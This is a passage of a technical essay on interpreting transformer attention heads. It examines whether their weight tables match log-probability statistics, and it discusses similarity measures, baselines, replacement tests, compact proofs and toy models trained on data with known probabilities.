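| Attended token | Score in head 1 | Output of head 1 | Score in head 2 | Output of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | nothing | 20 | nothing |
| B | 20 | nothing | 0 | nothing |
| C | 10 | raises T | 10 | raises F |
| D | 10 | raises F | 10 | raises T |
| Q | 0 | nothing | 0 | nothing |

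If the text starts with B, head 1 puts nearly all its attention on B and outputs nothing. If the text starts with A, head 1 attends to the second letter and makes the right answer for that case more likely. Head 2 does the same with A and B exchanged. B affects the prediction only by taking attention away from C or D, and no skip-trigram describes that effect.

The example also shows how a comparison with counted statistics can mislead. Half the texts with a C end in T, so the pointwise mutual information of C and T is zero. The two heads' entries for C and T have equal size and opposite sign, so they also add up to zero. The sum matches the statistic exactly, but the statistic contains none of the information the model uses to predict the last letter.

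Shlegeris also argues that the tables can't be interpreted without knowing the data. In head 1, the score of 20 for B matters only because B occurs in the same texts as C and D. If they never occurred together, changing the score from 20 to 10 would not affect any prediction, so training would not push the score toward either value. He also imagines a head that raises the logits of nouns related to those in a news article. In computer code, the head might put nearly all its attention on programming keywords that have almost no effect on the logits. Its skip-trigrams for nouns would then be inactive in code, but the table entries for those nouns would not show this.

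Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention on a token technically depends on all the others. One can keep their description and add that skip-trigrams compete for attention, with the scores determining which ones get the most. This gives up the idea that each entry has a meaning of its own, but the scores still determine what a head does on unusual text, where a summary of its behavior on typical text may be wrong.

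### The same entry in different texts

The effect of the competition depends on how many tokens take part. Suppose one token has a score of 2, the others are fillers with a score of 0, and that one token's output-value entry for some next token is 5.

| Fillers | Attention on the token | Added to the logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

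The last column compares the promoted token with one whose logit the head leaves alone. Both table entries are the same in every row, but the effect ranges from very strong to almost zero. The token would need a score of 4.3 to have the same effect among 30 fillers as among three. Heads that attend only to the last few tokens avoid most of this variation, because the number of competitors stays small. But one strong competitor, such as an attention sink, can take as much attention as many weak ones.

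In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. They studied features of each head's output instead of next-token logits. They found these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, on each head. One first-layer feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If the text also contains "twitter", the feature's activation stays low. For the query from "com", "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but it contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119).

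Friedman and colleagues report in their abstract that over a fourth of first-layer features have such a distractor, while in their introduction they give the figure as over a third. Their method is rough because it checks only the strongest pair of tokens for each feature. But they also tested the effect directly by adding one to four copies of the distractor to the front of texts that contained a feature's usual pattern. The feature's average activation fell as they added copies. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of examples with the pattern also contained the distractor, so a description of the feature that omits the distractor would be right most of the time.

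Skip-trigrams are therefore still a useful approximation in this model. About 100 rules were enough to predict fairly well whether a typical feature was active, though less well in the later layers. The test was lenient, because it compared the feature's strongest activations with random texts in which the feature was inactive. Friedman and colleagues also found that ranking the rules by the weights alone caught fewer of the active cases, but gave fewer false alarms, than ranking them by gradients measured on a small sample of text. Some knowledge of the data helps, as Shlegeris argued, but the weights alone were also useful.

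### Averaging logits and mixing probabilities

Even with the attention weights known, a head doesn't combine its evidence in the way a probabilistic reading would suggest. Suppose each attended position $j$ comes with its own prediction $P_j(y)$ of the next token, and the output-value column holds its logarithm. The head averages the logarithms, so on its own it predicts

$$Q(y) \propto \prod_j P_j(y)^{a_j} ,$$

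a weighted geometric mean. If exactly one position is relevant, and the attention weight $a_j$ is the probability that it is position $j$, the correct prediction is the ordinary weighted mean $\sum_j a_j P_j(y)$. The two can be far apart. Here are two positions with equal attention:

| Next token | Position 1 predicts | Position 2 predicts | Mixed probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
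| harbour | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| kitchen | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| garden | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Averaging the logits favours "garden", which is unlikely but not ruled out at either position. The example from Snell and colleagues, in which two bad positions together make the correct output 86% likely, works the same way.

Even if a head's attention weights were exact posterior probabilities and its output-value columns were exact log-probabilities, its prediction would still be wrong unless one position got all the attention or all positions gave the same prediction. Since training lowers the loss of the prediction, there is no reason to expect it to produce both tables in this form in the same head.

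Copying from the context has a similar problem. Suppose the correct probabilities of three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the head puts exactly these amounts of attention on earlier copies of them. Each copy raises its own logit by $c$ and leaves the other two alone, so the logits are $0.7c$, $0.2c$ and $0.1c$. To get the ratio of the first two tokens right, we need

$$(0.7 - 0.2)\,c = \log\frac{0.7}{0.2}, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 2.5 .$$

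To get the ratio of the last two right, we need

$$(0.2 - 0.1)\,c = \log\frac{0.2}{0.1}, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 6.9 .$$

| Correct probability | Prediction with $c = 2.5$ | Prediction with $c = 6.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The best compromise for this one context is a $c$ of about 2.9, which gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.17 and 0.12 and adds only 0.006 to the loss. But $c$ has to be the same in all contexts. If the correct probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same $c$ gives the first token a probability of only 0.89, and the extra loss is ten times as large. Small models that learn to copy the frequencies in their context have to deal with this mismatch somehow.

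The problem is worse with a realistic vocabulary. If there are 50,000 tokens and the head leaves nearly all of them at zero, $c$ has to be about 17 for the first token to reach a probability of 70%. The second token then gets less than 0.02% instead of 20%. A single head can copy frequencies accurately only if other parts of the model have already made most of the vocabulary unlikely.

### Why evidence does not add up

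Independent clues should add up in the logits, but a head averages them. Suppose several copies of the earlier token, with a score of 2 and an entry of 5, appear among 30 fillers.

| Copies | Attention on them | Added by the head | Added if each copy counted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

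The head's contribution cannot exceed 5. If the fillers increase in proportion, so that 16 copies are spread among 480 fillers, the contribution returns to 1.0. The contribution therefore depends on the density of clues in the text, regardless of the text's length. Repeated copies of one word are rarely independent evidence, but the arithmetic is the same for different words with equal scores and entries.

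An attention sink partly solves this problem. Suppose the first position has a score of 5, the informative tokens have a score of 0, and everything else scores far lower. One informative token then gets 0.7% of the attention and ten get 6.3%, so the total grows almost in proportion to their number. But the output-value entries have to be very large. A token with 0.7% of the attention needs an entry of about 150 to add 1 to a logit. Friedman and colleagues cite theoretical constructions of heads that count in this way, and they found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

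### Computations spread over several heads

The problem with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" becomes harder when there are more such phrases than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary results, describes one-layer models trained on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. Several of the skip-trigrams shared their first token but needed different outputs, such as "0 ... 1, then 4" and "0 ... 2, then 5". When there were more of these than heads, the models spread each one across at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition, by analogy with how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, and warned against studying heads in isolation.

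Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), the same team worked out how a simpler model with two heads did it. Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the output that would complete the skip-trigram. Head 1 attends to 0 if it is present, and outputs nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels what head 0 wrote. With an effect of 5 on the logit, the sums for the current token 1 are:

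| Is there an earlier 0? | Head 0 adds to "4" | Head 1 adds to "4" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Two heads are enough for a large number of skip-trigrams with a common first token. In trained models, each head fills both roles for some of the skip-trigrams, so the roles are less neatly divided between heads. After the researchers understood the algorithm, they were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word for it.

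This model's tables are easy to misread. The prediction depends on whether 0 has occurred, but the output-value column for 0 is empty in both heads. Adding the heads' tables together could reveal a log-probability table if heads that attend to the same token each contribute part of it, but here the columns for 1 are opposite in the two heads and sum to zero. All the information is in the difference between $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, the attention that the two heads put on the current token, and the effect on the logit of "4" is $5(\alpha_0 - \alpha_1)$.

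Adhikari trained tiny models on sequences that introduce two names, repeat one of them and end with the other, such as "John Mary Mary" followed by "John". The model with one head attended about equally to the first two names and copied both, so each got a probability of about 50%. The model with two heads always predicted the correct name. One head copied both names. The other head's output was closest to the difference between the correct name and the wrong one, so adding the two outputs largely cancelled the wrong name.

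Adhikari's claim that skip-trigrams cannot solve this task holds only for skip-trigrams that ignore position. A model could also solve it by raising the log-probabilities of the names in the first two places and lowering that of the name in the third, without any competition between tokens. Shlegeris's four texts are the clearer counterexample. Adhikari also applied the eigenvalue test for copying, which gave the first head the maximum score of 1 and the second head 0.55. So we can clearly identify the copying head from its weights, but we need to see where the second head attends to tell that it suppresses.

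Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a toy model closer to superposition in the original sense. The researchers generated data from five artificial heads and trained a model to reproduce it with two heads, each a weighted combination of the five. These combinations resembled the regular geometric arrangements in earlier toy models of superposed features, but mostly when each artificial head had a sparse output-value product. Because the model received the five attention patterns as input and only had to learn how to combine them, the result shows that training can find such a compression, but not that a transformer would build one through its own query-key weights.

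There is some evidence that real models spread computations over heads too. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with layers of many small heads (about 6,000 per layer in Pythia and 32,000 in Llama), each of which writes in a single direction. They trained these layers to reproduce the originals using only a small fraction of the heads at a time. About 25% of the small heads corresponded to parts of several original heads. In related work on an 18-layer model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*) learned features that could each combine the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Both results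 depend on how the researchers divided a layer into parts, so the 25% figure is not a fixed property of the models.

Some of a computation shared by several heads can still be read from their tables. A token with high attention scores and an almost empty output-value column may be a switch that turns other entries off. If two heads have opposite columns for the same token, one can look for another token that draws attention away in one head but not in the other. A search of the weights can find both patterns, but checking whether the tokens actually occur together requires text.

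A head's output-value table also limits how much the head can change a prediction, whatever the text. The head outputs a weighted average of the table's columns, so in a one-layer model without normalisation it can't change the log-odds between two next tokens by more than the largest difference between their entries in any column. If the entries for "mind" and "bay" never differ by more than 2 in the same column, the head can't change the odds between them by more than a factor of 7.4. With several heads, the log-odds limits add up.

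## Measuring whether a weight table matches a probability table

The correlation between a head's table and counts from text depends on which constants one subtracts, how one treats pairs of tokens that never occur, and how much weight one gives rare tokens. A high correlation may also reflect only which tokens are common. A table can match a statistic perfectly without mattering to the model's predictions, so the comparison also needs a test of what the head does.

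### Preparing the tables

Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output, so the comparison should ignore such constants. For the output-value table, this means subtracting from each attended token's column its mean over the possible next tokens. For the query-key table, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, it means subtracting from each current token's row its mean over the earlier tokens. The target table of counted statistics needs the same centering.

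The output-value table is also determined only up to a vector shared by all attended tokens, because the direct path can supply that vector instead. Subtracting each next token's mean over all attended tokens removes it. The target can then be either $\log P(y \mid a)$ or pointwise mutual information, since the two differ only by $\log P(y)$, which is the same for every $a$. Subtracting the corresponding means from the query-key table would be a mistake, because adding a constant to an earlier token's column changes how much attention that token gets.

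Zero counts are harder to deal with. If a source token occurs 1,000 times, at least 49,000 of 50,000 possible next tokens never follow it, and each of these has a log-probability of minus infinity. One remedy is to mix the counts with overall token frequencies:

$$\tilde P(y \mid a) = \frac{n_{ay} + \lambda P(y)}{n_a + \lambda} ,$$

where $n_{ay}$ is the count of the pair and $n_a$ the count of the source token. With $\lambda = 10$, every unseen pair gets a pointwise mutual information of −4.6. With $\lambda = 1$ it gets −6.9. If all cells count equally, an arbitrary choice therefore determines nearly the whole column.

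Weighting each cell by the smoothed frequency of its pair largely solves this. With $\lambda = 10$, the unseen pairs in that column together have at most 1% of the column's weight. These weights also roughly reflect how much an error in each cell raises the loss. The means subtracted earlier should use the same weights.

Another option is to leave out pairs with few or no occurrences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing a model's activations with such statistics. Leaving them out avoids having to choose $\lambda$, but the measure would then not penalize a table that strongly promoted impossible pairs.

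The last step is to fit a scale. Let $m_k$ and $t_k$ be the centred entries of the weight table and the target, and $w_k$ their weights. The scale with the smallest squared error is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k t_k}{\sum_k w_k m_k^2} .$$

If the output-value table holds pointwise mutual information divided by the attention weight, the derivation predicts that $s$ should be near the head's typical attention weight on informative tokens. For the query-key table, $s$ should be near 1. A negative $s$ means the head suppresses what the statistic predicts. Fitting a separate scale for each source token allows for differences in attention, but it adds 50,000 free parameters. A negative scale would also make a column that is anticorrelated with the target count as a match.

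### Measures of similarity

The Pearson correlation of the centred entries is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k t_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k m_k^2 \, \sum_k w_k t_k^2}} .$$

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means, so the two are equal if the tables are already centred. If they aren't, cosine similarity can be misleading. For example, the logits (12, 11, 10) and (10, 11, 12) rank three tokens in opposite orders and have a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.99.

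Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k w_k (t_k - s\, m_k)^2}{\sum_k w_k t_k^2} ,$$

which equals $r^2$ when $s$ is the fitted scale. If we fix $s$ in advance, for example at the measured attention weight, explained variance also penalises entries of the wrong size and can be negative.

Row-wise Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the extra loss from predicting with the table's probabilities instead of the true ones, so it has the same units as the loss. The table's probabilities come from a softmax over the scaled entries for one source token. If the target is pointwise mutual information, $\log P(y)$ has to be added to the entries before the softmax. Attention distributions on the query-key side can be compared in the same way, as Kamoda and colleagues did when they removed one term of the score at a time.

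| Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | overall scale |
| Cosine similarity | overall scale, and much else if the tables share a large constant |
| Spearman correlation | everything except the order |
| Explained variance, fitted scale | overall scale and sign |
| Row-wise KL divergence | most errors on rare tokens |

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity, but for Pythia-1.4B it compares the tables' covariance matrices instead of the tables themselves. This is a weaker comparison because reordering a table's columns leaves the covariances between its rows unchanged. A match therefore shows that tokens with similar rows in one table also have similar rows in the other, but not that those rows have high values for the right tokens. The cosine similarity of two covariance matrices also can't be negative,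 so unrelated tables will usually score above zero.

### Logarithms or probabilities

Suppose a column of the output-value table holds the exact log-probabilities of the three next tokens from the earlier example. A researcher who compares the column with the probabilities instead of the log-probabilities will get nearly the same result.

| Probability | Centred probability | Logarithm | Centred logarithm |
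|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37 | −0.36 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | −0.13 | −1.61 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | −2.30 | −0.88 |

When entries are weighted equally, the correlation between the two centred columns is 0.98. A correlation of 0.95 between a weight table and probabilities would therefore be almost as good evidence that the table matches log-probabilities as that it matches probabilities.

The two become indistinguishable as the distribution approaches uniformity. Write each of $N$ probabilities as $P(y) = (1 + \varepsilon_y)/N$. For small $\varepsilon_y$,

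$$\log P(y) = -\log N + \log(1 + \varepsilon_y) \approx -\log N + \varepsilon_y ,$$

so the centred logarithms are approximately $\varepsilon_y$, while the centred probabilities are exactly $\varepsilon_y / N$. For probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the centred logarithms are 0.08, −0.01 and −0.07, and so are the centred probabilities multiplied by three. No measure that fits a scale can separate them.

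Rare tokens do separate them. Here is a column with five possible next tokens:

| Probability | Centred probability | Centred logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| 0.009 | −0.19 | −1.51 |
| 0.001 | −0.20 | −3.71 |

The last two tokens are nearly tied in the second column but 2.2 apart in the third. How much this affects the result depends on the measure. The table below shows how well the probabilities match the logarithms in both examples.

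| Measure | Three tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation, equal weights | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Pearson correlation, weighted by probability | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Explained variance, equal weights | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence at the best scale | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Weighting by frequency makes the comparison more relevant to the loss, but it also makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. Reporting both versions is therefore useful, with the equally weighted one restricted to pairs that occur often enough to give reliable estimates. The standard error of a log-probability estimated from $n$ occurrences of a pair is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best test cases are common source tokens with uncommon successors. For example, if a source token occurs a million times, a next token with a probability of 0.0001 follows it about 100 times, and its log-probability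 is accurate to about 0.1.

A head is unlikely to fit the rare pairs well, because they barely affect the loss and the head's rank is limited. If the logarithms fit the common pairs but not the rare ones, the head may still be approximating log-probabilities as well as 64 dimensions allow. Fixing the scale gives some independent evidence, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, whereas two log-probabilities often differ by 5 or more. If the entries of a column span several units after being multiplied by the measured attention weight, they can't be plain probabilities.

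The target table also depends on the stage of training, since the first gradient step writes centred probabilities into the weights. Im and colleagues derive their target from early training, so it is a table of centred probabilities multiplied by the frequency of the first token, without logarithms.

### Baselines

Token frequency is the simplest alternative explanation for a match. Common tokens have high log-probabilities after almost any source token, so a table in which every entry in column $y$ is $\log P(y)$ can correlate well with a log-probability table while containing no information about pairs. A weight table can easily get this pattern from the unembedding matrix. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the logarithm of a token's average output probability is close to a linear function of its unembedding vector, mostly along one shared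 direction. Any head that writes along that direction raises the logits of common tokens, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

Wang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained linear probes to predict statistics of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from the residual stream of Pythia-1B. For each statistic they report the explained variance on unseen token pairs or triples, at the best layer:

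| Context | Log-probability of the token | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.886 | – |
| previous token | 0.824 | 0.625 |
| previous two tokens | 0.764 | 0.179 |

The mutual information in the last row measures only what the token two places back adds once the previous token is known. The log-probability in that row includes this contribution, but most of the predictable variation in the log-probability comes from simpler statistics. These probes use activations, but the same problem arises with weight tables. A fair comparison either reports how well $\log P(y)$ does by itself or subtracts each next token's mean over the attended tokens, which removes the effect of frequency.

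A second baseline comes from randomly reassigning the columns of the output-value table to source tokens. This shuffle preserves the frequency pattern but destroys any information about pairs, so repeating it many times shows how high the score can get by chance. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it would treat the table's billions of entries as independent, even though two far smaller matrices generate them all. Under such a test, a correlation of 0.0001 would count as significant. If a researcher picks the best of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they should compare it with the best of 144 shuffled heads.

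As a related control, Wang and colleagues give each word or sequence of words a random label drawn from the real distribution of labels, train a second probe on these labels, and subtract its score from the first probe's. They also compare their subspaces with random ones of the same dimension. A random subspace of dimension $k$ in a $d$-dimensional stream captures a fraction $k/d$ of the variation on average. For one head of GPT-2 small that is $64/768$, or 8.3%, so a fitting procedure has some variation to fit even when the head's weights are random.

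The third baseline leaves out the head by replacing its weight products with the identity. The output-value table then becomes the direct path $W_U W_E$, and the query-key table becomes $W_E^\top W_E$. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings and to occur in the same texts, so the embeddings alone may reproduce much of the statistic. If a table without the head matches the target as well as the head's table does, the match is not evidence about the head.

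Finally, a head's score should be compared with that of the best possible table of the same rank, because, as Wong explains, the head dimension limits the rank of both tables. When the weights have the form $P(a)P(y)$, we can find this best table directly by multiplying each entry of the centred target by the square root of its weight, taking a singular value decomposition, keeping the 64 largest singular values, and undoing the multiplication. A head that explains 30% of the variance is doing well if the best table of rank 64 explains 35%, but badly if that table explains 90%. This limit is slightly too high, because a real head must also build its table from the model's fixed embeddings.

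### Tests of prediction and replacement

A head whose weight table matches a probability table may still behave differently on real text. According to Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, an online guide to testing interpretability claims, the weights establish which attention pattern a head favors, but checking whether that pattern occurs on the relevant inputs requires looking at activations.

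One way to measure the match is to predict activations from the weights, as Friedman and colleagues did with their skip-trigram rules. They report precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict). Their test set contained equal numbers of active and inactive cases, so a rule that always predicts "active" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.67. They gave a precision of 1 to any rule that never predicted an activation. This convention favours rules that predict too few activations, and may account for some of the high precision of rules ranked by weights alone.

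A replacement test goes further by putting the proposed description into the model. For an output-value table, this would mean swapping in the counted log-probabilities at the fitted scale and measuring the loss. That loss is only meaningful when compared with the loss after deleting the head. For example, if the original loss is 3.00 and the replacement raises it to 3.02, the description recovers 80% of the head's contribution when deletion raises the loss to 3.10, but nothing measurable when deletion also raises it to 3.02.

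Two studies from 2026 ran replacement tests that substituted new attention patterns but left the value and output weights in place.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write a short Python program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt summarised where the head attended in a few simple children's stories, and the program had to reproduce the attention pattern from the text alone. Claude then revised each program once after seeing its best and worst cases. The full set of programs cost about $150.

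They scored each program by intersection over union, the sum of the smaller of the two attention weights in every cell divided by the sum of the larger. If a head attends with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Programs written for one head often fitted another better. When Hayes and colleagues let each head use the best program in the library, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. (An appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two, compared with 46% and 28% for the programs written for the heads themselves.)

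These averages are hard to judge. Choosing the best of many programs raises the score, and the random and uniform baselines weren't chosen that way. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, so a program that always attends to the first token would score well, but the baselines didn't include one.

The replacement test is more informative. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best-scoring heads, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. With 25% of the heads replaced, they report an average increase in perplexity as low as 16%, or about 0.15 in the loss. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads. So the pattern matters, and the model can't simply adapt to any input from these heads.

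Deleting the heads did much less harm than giving them the wrong program. In GPT-2 and Llama, deletion was worse than the right program at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced, probably because the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks that contribute little to the model.

On six question-answering tests, the models lost little accuracy when programs replaced 30% to 40% of their heads. Deleting heads again worked about as well as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test had only 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the programs describe the heads correctly.

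### Fixed attention patterns

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced attention with a description that contains no token content at all. They trained a model of GPT-2 small's shape with 124 million parameters. Halfway through, they measured how much each head's attention pattern varied across 32 texts, and fixed the least variable heads at their average pattern for the rest of training. To save memory they approximated each average by

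$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k}}} ,$$

with one number for each position and one for each distance. This is a positional kernel with the content factors all set to 1.

Fixing 25% of the heads increased perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing 50% increased it by 2.49%. In a billion-parameter model, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. The chosen heads were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely, like the six heads with wide kernels in GPT-2's first layer. Even if their query-key tables correlate with some statistic of text, the model can evidently do without them.

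A separate comparison with three random seeds shows how much of this depends on the pattern and on the choice of heads:

| Change to 50% of the heads | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Average pattern, least variable heads | 2.50% |
| Deletion of the same heads | 3.03% |
| Average pattern, random heads in the same layers | 3.63% |

In one comparison at 25%, the average pattern did only slightly better than the four alternatives, which included randomly generated ones. It raised perplexity by 0.66%, while they raised it by 0.67% to 0.78%. The model still had half of its training left, so it could learn to work around a poor description. When Li and colleagues fixed the heads only after training had finished, perplexity rose by 8.17%.

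A replacement test shows whether the description fits the heads a model already has only if the other weights stay unchanged. If training continues after the replacement, the test shows whether a model can work with the described heads. In Qwen3-4B, which had no further training, fixing 10% of the heads reduced accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and fixing more heads did more damage.

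A head with fixed attention can still be useful, because its value vectors depend on the text. After training on lists of 8 key-value pairs, the 124-million-parameter model with fixed attention in 25% of its heads recalled 54% of the values in lists of 64 pairs, compared with between 26% and 29% for the ordinary model and two models with deleted heads.

### Compact proofs

Replacement tests give an average over the texts the researcher used, while a compact proof turns the interpretation into a guarantee that covers all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a one-layer transformer with one head. The model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

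Both tables are easy to interpret in these models. The query-key table is close to rank one, with its largest singular value about 620 times the next. The score depends almost entirely on the attended number and rises by 1.24 on average when that number goes up by one, so the head gives 63 about 3.4 times as much attention as 62. The output-value table's diagonal entries are about 22 higher than the others on average, so the head copies what it attends to. This interpretation doesn't depend on either table holding log-probabilities.

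The simplest proof of the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the interpretation to skip most of these runs. Because the head outputs an average, a mixture of wrong numbers can't make the model's output wrong if none of them would do so alone. It is then enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

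Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the simplified description, for example the query-key table with its rank-one approximation, and assume the worst about everything the description leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment a pessimal ablation. Suppose the correct logit leads by 10, and three unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 4. The proof must count this input as an error, even if the three effects cancel in practice.

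| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the trend in attention scores to group inputs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the query-key table by rank one | 67.5% | 4 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. A still cruder treatment of the query-key table lowered the guarantee to 31.6%, and some other shortcuts guaranteed almost nothing. The models were just as accurate in every case, so the lower figures reflect gaps in the description.

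A better description gives a better guarantee. Among proofs of about the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose query-key tables were closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade an interpretation's accuracy and simplicity together. The same approach could in principle test a log-probability table, by replacing the trained table with the counted one and bounding the loss. Gross and colleagues bounded accuracy, but they say the method extends to the loss with only a little work.

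The main obstacle is that small errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately by rank one, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They also found no short description of how the output-value table copies, so they had to compute that table in full in their proofs. Their models had no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation.

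More layers make the problem worse. *BlockCert* (2025) gives certificates for simplified versions of whole blocks in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, and adds up the errors from block to block. If each block can amplify an incoming error by a factor $L$ and adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $n$ blocks is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) .$$

For 12 blocks this is $21\epsilon$ if $L$ is 1.1, but $4095\epsilon$ if $L$ is 2.

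*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by limiting its certificates to small changes to a single input. The certificates can guarantee, for example, that the positions with the most attention stay the same under any such change, but not that the interpretation holds for other texts.

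## Small models trained on data with known probabilities

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of the next token, and counting gives only an estimate. Researchers who write the program that generates the training data know every probability exactly, so they can check a trained model against the true values. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The model's predictions match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.
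- Its attention weights match posterior probabilities.
- One of its weight products matches a table of log-probabilities.

A model can satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others. Most of the evidence concerns predictions and attention. The closest match between a head's weights and a log-probability table comes from a model whose structure the researchers had largely fixed in advance.

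### A log-probability table outside the heads

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences that mostly followed the bigram probabilities of a Shakespeare text with 65 distinct characters. In each sequence, a few characters were triggers, and each trigger was always followed by the same output character. For example, "s" may follow every "t" in one sequence, while "t" may have a different output in the next. A model therefore needs the general bigram table, which it can store in its weights, and an induction head to copy the character that followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

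An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To find out where each kind of knowledge goes, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model. They froze the embeddings, the unembedding and the value matrices at random values, and trained only the two key matrices, the second head's output matrix and one linear feed-forward layer. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a single matrix can store any table of numbers $\alpha_{yb}$:

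$$W = \sum_{b,\,y} \alpha_{yb}\, u_y e_b^\top .$$

Here $e_b$ is the embedding of character $b$ and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of character $y$, both of length about 1. Multiplying $W$ by $u_y$ on one side and $e_b$ on the other gives approximately $\alpha_{yb}$. The same calculation with a head's weights in place of $W$ gives an output-value table.

Bietti and colleagues then worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. They put the log-probability table, with $\alpha_{yb} = \log P(y \mid b)$, in the feed-forward layer. The second head's output matrix maps each character to itself, and its key matrix matches a trigger with the position just after an earlier copy of it. Someone looking for log-probabilities in this model's heads would find only something like an identity matrix.

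The trained weights partly agreed with this solution. For the heads, the researchers counted how often the largest entry was in the right place, which ignores the entries' sizes. For the feed-forward layer, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true bigram probabilities and the layer's own predictions, averaged over the 65 characters. In their plot, the divergence falls quickly from a little over 2 to around 1, then rises slightly late in training.

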